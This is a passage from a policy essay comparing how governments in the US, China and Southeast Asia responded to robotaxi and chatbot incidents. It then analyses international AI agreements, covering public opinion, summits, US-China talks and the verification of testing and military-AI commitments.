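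One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in firefighters' way at two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive five times in three hours with the locations of blocked streets, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

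Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Waymo suspended service that evening and resumed a day later. The official reaction depended on who had the power to act.

San Francisco could complain about the service but not suspend it. At a hearing in March, Waymo apologized and described its improvements but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The city asked the state to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans, test them with local agencies and share data on stalled cars. In its filing, the transport agency observed that companies cooperate best with cities while they are waiting for a permit.

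In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. CBT News reports that both regulators looked into the incident but neither stopped the service. New DMV rules gave companies until July 1, 2026, to set up a dedicated emergency phone line and fit each car with a way for emergency crews to talk to a remote operator, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The rules carry out a 2024 state law, so, like China's safety standard, they were not simply a reaction to the accident.

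In August 2026, California cleared Waymo to carry passengers in more of the state, although San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff rejected the objection because road safety was the DMV's responsibility and general policy questions belonged in a separate proceeding. Staff did ask Waymo how it would protect passengers in a major disruption. But a draft decision in the separate proceeding, Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers exemptions, airports and lapsed permits, and has no section on the emergency plans San Francisco had asked the commission to take up early.

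The federal government had no law that let it suspend robotaxis nationwide. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, reports that Congress failed to pass autonomous vehicle bills in 2017 and 2021, and that a new bill was still a draft in May 2026. The federal road safety agency can investigate defects and order recalls, but companies don't need a federal license to run robotaxis.

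### Why California was harder on Cruise

California can act much more forcefully, as it showed after a collision on October 2, 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. It said the cars were not safe enough for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The main dispute was whether the company had properly told officials about the dragging. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports, and later a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business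 that December.

Less than two months before the collision, state regulators had overruled San Francisco's objections and let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. The city's complaints about blocked streets had not changed the state's position, but the injury and the dispute over Cruise's honesty did. American anxiety about AI products can't explain why the DMV treated Cruise and Waymo so differently, because both operated in California and faced much the same public.

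### Xiaomi and Grok

China was more lenient after a much deadlier accident. On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car crashed into a concrete barrier on a highway in Anhui province, killing three university students. Xiaomi said that a driver-assistance system was steering the car at 116 kilometers per hour when it warned of an obstacle, and that the driver took over seconds before the crash. Many people online were furious at Xiaomi and at advertising that implied such systems could replace a driver.

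In April the industry ministry called in dozens of carmakers and told them not to describe driver assistance as "autonomous driving" or use software updates to test unfinished features on customers. In September Xiaomi recalled more than 110,000 cars to improve their driver-assistance software. But officials did not stop sales of the SU7 or switch off driver assistance across the industry. This may be partly because the driver was legally in charge of the car, and because millions of Chinese people already owned cars with similar features.

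Indonesia and Malaysia are among the countries most excited about AI, and they were the first to block Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, over sexualized images. Indonesia blocked it on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia the next day. Malaysia restored access after 12 days and Indonesia after about three weeks, once the company had promised safeguards. The images also caused outrage in Britain, where people are much more nervous about AI. The British communications regulator opened an investigation, but Grok stayed available.

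Both blocks count against the idea that countries that are optimistic about AI let AI companies do as they like. But the two governments already had strict laws against pornography and regularly blocked websites, and neither had a large stake in xAI's success. They might be more lenient with a company that employed thousands of their own citizens.

### What explains the official reactions

The table compares these cases and adds an accident in Zhuzhou, China, where a robotaxi from the company Hello reportedly put two people in the hospital in December 2025.

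| Case | Harm | Main official response | Length of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, Wuhan, 2026 | Stranded passengers, no reported injuries | Nationwide freeze on new licenses | About three months; about four for service in Wuhan |
| Hello, Zhuzhou, 2025 | Two people in the hospital | Local suspension | No restart date announced |
| Xiaomi, Anhui, 2025 | Three deaths | Limits on advertising and software updates | No halt to sales |
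| Waymo, San Francisco, 2025 | Delays to an ambulance, fire crews and buses | Hearing and requests for information | None |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Serious injury to a pedestrian | Suspension of state permits, federal fines | Cruise never resumed driverless rides |
| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Sexualized images of real people | National blocks | About three weeks and 12 days |

Restrictions matched the severity of the accidents in the two California cases but not in the Chinese ones, where the accident with no injuries led to the widest restriction and the one with three deaths did not stop sales. Chinese officials seem to have worried more about large-scale disruption. Hu, writing for the business site Bamboo Works, argues that one broken robotaxi is a product problem, while a hundred stopped in traffic look more like an infrastructure failure.

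The number of cars can't be the whole explanation either, since far more Waymo cars were caught in the San Francisco blackout than Baidu cars in the Wuhan outage. But Waymo's trouble began with a power cut that was not its fault, whereas police blamed the Wuhan outage on a system fault. Most of Waymo's cars also recovered by themselves. San Francisco officials say that blackouts and earthquakes are predictable, so a robotaxi company should be ready for them.

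Licensing power explains why the Chinese response could cover the whole country. Three ministries could call in officials from every city with robotaxis, and no American agency could do the same. But it doesn't explain why the ministries used that power. California had the authority to suspend Waymo's permits, as it had suspended Cruise's, but decided not to.

Official reactions are also weak evidence of how tolerant the public is. Hu reports that passengers caught in the Wuhan outage complained about being trapped and about poor emergency support, but that users in Dongguan, where Baidu had paused its service for safety checks, were sorry to lose it. In California, 29 organizations and individuals, including groups for blind people and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, wrote in support of Waymo's expansion, but San Francisco's emergency management director complained that her staff were becoming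 "default roadside assistance" for the cars. People who write to a regulator or post a complaint are not a random sample. A better measure would be to describe the same breakdown to randomly chosen people in both countries and ask how long the service should stop.

Fear of unrest may explain much of China's caution about robotaxis. In 2024 Baidu's growing fleet in Wuhan alarmed taxi drivers, and residents protested. According to Bloomberg, regulators then froze new approvals for several months to calm people down, although no major accident had occurred. One passenger told Fortune (2024) that he enjoyed his driverless ride and planned to take more, but thought the government should worry about what would happen if every taxi driver lost their job.

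The earlier fight over ride-hailing apps shows how this pressure works. *From Taxi to Didi* (Xiong and Qiao, 2025) draws on 339 interviews in 21 Chinese cities. Taxi drivers, who often came from the same county and lived close together, could quickly organize a strike or block a road. One database recorded 1,204 collective actions over taxis and ride-hailing between 2014 and 2024. In several cities the authorities responded to strikes with stricter rules for the apps. The paper didn't study driverless cars, but robotaxis threaten the same drivers' livelihoods.

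San Diego's taxi industry also objected to robotaxis in writing, and California's regulators ruled that its concerns about jobs were outside the scope of the decision. Wuhan's drivers could not vote out the officials responsible, yet a national pause followed the protests there. The threat of collective action, which made county officials more responsive in the experiment by Chen, Pan and Xu, may have mattered more in Wuhan than the average person's excitement about AI. Taxi drivers can block a road, but people harmed by a chatbot's bad advice or an unfair hiring program are scattered and may never learn that AI was involved, so officials could find their complaints much easier to ignore.

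## Consequences for international agreements

Officials who regulate robotaxis mainly have to consider people in their own country, but those who negotiate an AI agreement also have to satisfy a foreign government. In a 1988 article, the political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game. At one level, negotiators bargain with each other, and at the other, each has to get the result accepted at home by a legislature, a ruling party, powerful industries or the public.

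A government's win-set is the set of international agreements it could get accepted at home. Two governments can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

### Two countries and a testing rule

Suppose two countries are negotiating how strictly both must test powerful AI models before release, on a scale from 0 (no tests) to 10 (very demanding tests). In the country whose public is more anxious about AI, legislators would reject anything below 4 as too weak to matter, and companies could block anything above 8. That country's win-set, the range of agreements it could accept domestically, is 4 to 8.

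Leaders of the hopeful country would accept anything from 2 to 7, but their public might not let them. The table shows how the public's attitude affects the overlap.

| Public in the hopeful country | Win-set of the hopeful country | Overlap with the anxious country |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly enthusiastic, resists anything above 6 | 2 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| Very enthusiastic, resists anything above 4 | 2 to 4 | Only 4 |
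| Extremely enthusiastic, resists anything above 3 | 2 to 3 | None |
| Enthusiastic, but leaves the matter to its leaders | 2 to 7 | 4 to 7 |

Public enthusiasm for AI shrinks the overlap only if people would punish their leaders for accepting strict tests. The overlap is widest in the table when the public is enthusiastic about AI but leaves the rules to the government. Researchers couldn't distinguish these two kinds of public with a survey that asks only about excitement.

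Leaving the matter to leaders helps only if they want limits. If they would accept at most 3, there is no deal, however little the public interferes.

Public resistance also affects the terms of a deal. Putnam noted that a negotiator who is constrained at home can use this to win concessions. With a win-set of 2 to 4, the hopeful country can truthfully say that it can't go higher, and the anxious country has to accept 4 or go without a deal. A government that can ignore its public has more room to agree, but it can't use this argument.

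Anxious publics can also prevent an agreement. If people in the anxious country saw anything below 7 as a betrayal, they would rule out an agreement even with the mildly enthusiastic public. How long they hold out should depend on what they expect to happen without a deal. If they think the hopeful country would otherwise do no testing, they might settle for 3.

Putnam expected that turning a negotiation into a political fight would often shrink a country's win-set, because it brings in people who don't mind if the talks fail. Leicht has a similar worry about making AI a prominent issue.

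It also matters why a public is enthusiastic about AI. If Qian is right that many Chinese people adopt AI because they fear being left behind, they might resist a strictness of 6 for Chinese companies alone but accept it if American companies faced the same rule. Such enthusiasm would be less of an obstacle to a treaty than to a national law.

### Do people want international rules?

In the seven-country conjoint experiment that compared safety with innovation, Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between national and international rules. Respondents in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

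Excitement about AI doesn't explain these results. Indians are nearly as excited about AI products as people in China are, but they side with the British and the Germans. Lundgren and Tallberg point instead to countries' positions in the AI race, since people in the two leading AI powers have the most to lose if international rules hold back their companies. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because only two countries lead the race.

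The preference for international rules was weak, at about three percentage points across all seven countries. It was stronger for military AI than for AI in the workplace or policing. Elites did not differ significantly from other people on this question, so officials may judge the public's wishes better here than they do on safety.

The Chinese result also doesn't mean that people in China would reject a treaty, since they rated every kind of proposal highly. Many treaties work through national laws. If China and the United States each passed a testing law and promised each other to enforce it, people who want national rules might be as satisfied as people who want international ones.

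An agreement also depends on whether people trust the other side. In the 25-country Pew survey of spring 2025, Poushter and colleagues asked people whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. In the countries outside the EU, a median of 48% trusted it, so its lead does not come only from its own citizens.

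These answers mostly follow people's general opinion of each power. In Indonesia and South Africa, where China is more popular than the United States, people are also more likely to trust China on AI. A trade dispute or a war could therefore reduce support for an AI agreement even if neither country changes how it handles AI.

The Pew question also leaves the reason for distrust unclear. A person might think that China's rules are too weak, that they mainly serve censorship, or that China would break its word. Only the last reason is directly about keeping an agreement. Pew did not survey people in China, so its data can't show how far they trust the United States.

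Most Americans preferred safe AI development to staying ahead of the rest of the world when Reuters/Ipsos made them choose in fall 2026. This suggests that voters would give a president some room to negotiate, although the question did not mention a treaty.

A more useful poll would randomly divide respondents into three groups. It could ask the first about a testing rule for American companies only, the second about the same rule for both American and Chinese companies, and the third about a rule for both with foreign inspectors. The differences in support would show how much voters care whether China is bound too, and whether they would accept inspections to make sure of it.

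### Four summits

Governments have held four major AI summits since 2023. The first was at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration about the risks of advanced AI. By the fourth, in New Delhi, the agenda had widened to include economic development and access to AI, and more than 80 countries signed the summit's statement. None of the statements in the table is legally binding.

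| Summit | Main subject of the statement | China | India | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks of advanced AI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Severe risks and how to recognize them | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
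| New Delhi, February 2026 | Sharing AI's benefits | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

Public mood about AI does not predict whether a government will sign a summit statement. The British were much more nervous than excited about AI products, yet their government hosted the first summit and refused to sign the statement at the third, in Paris. It complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security, so its refusal did not necessarily mean it opposed safety measures.

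American decisions depended more on who was president. Joe Biden's administration signed the first two statements. Donald Trump's administration refused to sign in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, but signed the statement in New Delhi a year later. Americans' worry about AI did not fall and rise with these decisions.

China's record gives some support to the idea that countries with enthusiastic publics avoid limits on AI. The one statement it didn't sign was the Seoul ministers' statement, in which governments promised to work out when an AI model's risks become severe enough to need special safeguards. But India, whose public is almost as excited about AI, did sign. China could also have had diplomatic reasons unrelated to AI for this single refusal.

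### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also started its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed it in 2025, but no country formally announced that it would join until July 16, 2026, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Li, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement that day and that WAICO officially launched at a conference in Shanghai on July 17.

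Twelve of the founding countries are in Asia and ten are in Africa, and the others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) describes the ceremony on July 31 at which five more countries signed: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam.

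WAICO's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). This broad aim doesn't commit members to testing models or restricting their use. A contributor to a discussion by the Central European think tank CEIAS thinks China's bid to lead AI governance is more aspirational than effective so far, but that Europe should worry that Serbia gave WAICO early legitimacy.

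It is hard to check whether countries with more optimistic publics were more likely to join the group led by China. Indonesia, one of the countries most excited about AI, is a founder. But international polls rarely cover countries such as Laos, Cuba and Togo, and the Russian and Iranian governments have their own reasons to join, regardless of public opinion about AI.

A comparison with a rival group also suggests that public mood matters little. The Global Partnership on AI, which formed a partnership with the OECD in 2024, had 15 founding members, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. They included India, South Korea and Singapore, where people are hopeful about AI or trust their government to regulate it, as well as Britain and the United States, where people are anxious. Brazil and Serbia belong to both the Global Partnership and its rival. Diplomatic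 ties and hopes of investment seem to explain membership better than public mood does.

### Talks between the United States and China

The most important negotiations are between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, which agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argue such talks serve US security because they reveal something about China's progress and weaknesses. A government with that motive would want talks even if its voters were not worried about AI.

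On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the talks that month produced a proposal for a system through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Less than a week later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November on AI's risks and benefits (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). Their statements used almost the same words, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government called it AI.

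Public pressure may have helped bring about the U.S. and Chinese pledge to cooperate more on AI. The announcement came after prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter AI regulation, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But the two countries had agreed to the talks months earlier, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

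In November, Bessent said the dialogue would also let the two sides share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human was involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

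Trump also said that he and Xi saw at least minimal guardrails as a good thing. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Trump* (2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). If leaders simply passed on their publics' feelings, Trump should have been the one asking for limits.

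These agreements are a poor test of what either public would accept. An alert channel and an exchange of testing methods would score close to 0 on the scale from 0 to 10, and almost any public would accept them, because they don't require any company to run a test or delay a product. They also needed no vote, whereas a formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate.

Rivalry continued throughout the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent argued that an American lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

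### Would an anxious country restrain only itself?

Some people fear that differences in public opinion about AI will put the more careful country at a disadvantage. Worried voters in the United States could force their government to slow down AI companies, while Chinese leaders would face no such demand and could let their companies catch up. Some evidence supports this fear. Chinese respondents barely preferred safety to innovation in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, and China's rules on severe risks are still weak.

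Voters in the United States and Britain are anxious about AI, but so far they have not won even a national law requiring AI testing. Local votes against data centers are the best example of one-sided restraint, because they slow construction in the United States but not in China.

Others answer that China's government has its own reasons to want limits. MIRI, an American research group that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, collects supporting statements by Chinese officials in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations said that humanity must be able to press a stop button. In 2024 Xi agreed with Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. In 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang described reckless competition between countries as a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. In July 2026 Xi called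 for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to prevent a loss of control.

If these statements are sincere, an enthusiastic Chinese public may not be an obstacle to an agreement. A ruling party that wants to control everything else has good reason to want control of AI, and a public that leaves the matter to its leaders would let the party accept strict limits.

But MIRI was looking for encouraging statements, and such statements are easy to make. China may also benefit from limits for reasons unrelated to safety. Its best models are some months behind American ones, so a cap on the most powerful models would restrict American companies first and give Chinese companies time to catch up.

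Actions that set back a government's own goals are better evidence of its commitment to safety. China's freeze on robotaxi licenses after the Wuhan breakdown held back an industry that the state had promoted, so officials are willing to restrain favored companies. But they were responding to visible disruption at home. For severe risks, a comparable step would be to stop a leading company from publishing a powerful open model, and China hasn't done that.

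Even a sincere Chinese promise may not last, because leaders who can accept an agreement without consulting the public can also abandon it that way. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the political damage leaders suffer at home when they break a public commitment. If the American public were worried enough about AI to punish a president for breaking a safety treaty, American promises would be more believable. Chinese negotiators could then have more reason to trust the United States than American negotiators would have to trust China.

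### What verification would add

Verification means checking whether the other side keeps its promises. It matters most when people don't trust a foreign government, and it can lead a country to accept a deal it would otherwise reject.

Suppose the two countries in the earlier example draft an agreement that sets the strictness of testing at 6. Legislators in the anxious country will accept it only if the expected strictness of testing in the hopeful country is at least 4. They think the hopeful country is equally likely to comply or to secretly do no testing. The expected strictness is then 3, so they vote no. If inspections raise the chance of compliance to 80%, the expected strictness is 4.8 and they vote yes, even though public optimism about AI hasn't changed in either country.

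Some promises are much easier to check than others.

| Promise | What a rival could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | The released model, by testing it again | Models that a company uses only internally |
| Limit the computing power used to train a model | Large data centers, chip purchases and electricity use | Training spread across many smaller sites |
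| Report serious incidents | Incidents that affect other countries | Incidents inside a company |
| Keep a human involved in major military decisions | Very little | Whether the human had time to disagree |

Chinese developers often publish their model weights, so American researchers can download the models and test them for dangerous capabilities. Chinese researchers can't do the same with the leading American models, because the companies keep the weights secret. Researchers can learn little from open weights about whether anyone tested a model before release, but they would be able to show that a company had claimed a dangerous model was safe.

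The agreement on military AI is the hardest to verify. Satellites can count missiles, but they can't show whether an officer considered an AI system's recommendation or approved it in two seconds. The incident channel has a similar problem, because it works only if the country where something goes wrong decides to use it.

Verification can also make a deal harder to accept. Inspectors might learn trade secrets or find weaknesses in a country's computer security. In the example, leaders of the hopeful country might accept a strictness of 6 without foreign inspectors but only 3 with them, and the overlap would disappear. Chinese respondents' preference for national rules suggests that foreign inspectors could be unpopular in China.

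Rival governments have agreed to inspections before. The Soviet Union resisted them on its territory for decades, then accepted them in a 1987 treaty with the United States that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Software is much easier to copy and hide than a missile, so inspectors enforcing an AI agreement would probably have to concentrate on chips and data centers. Pew's results suggest that more people might trust European inspectors than American or Chinese ones, although the American and Chinese governments would not necessarily let them in.

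Anxious voters would also need to see the results of monitoring. Intelligence agencies can watch data centers in secret, which might satisfy a president but not a public that doubts the president takes AI's risks seriously. Published inspection reports would reassure voters more, but they would also reveal more about each country's technology.
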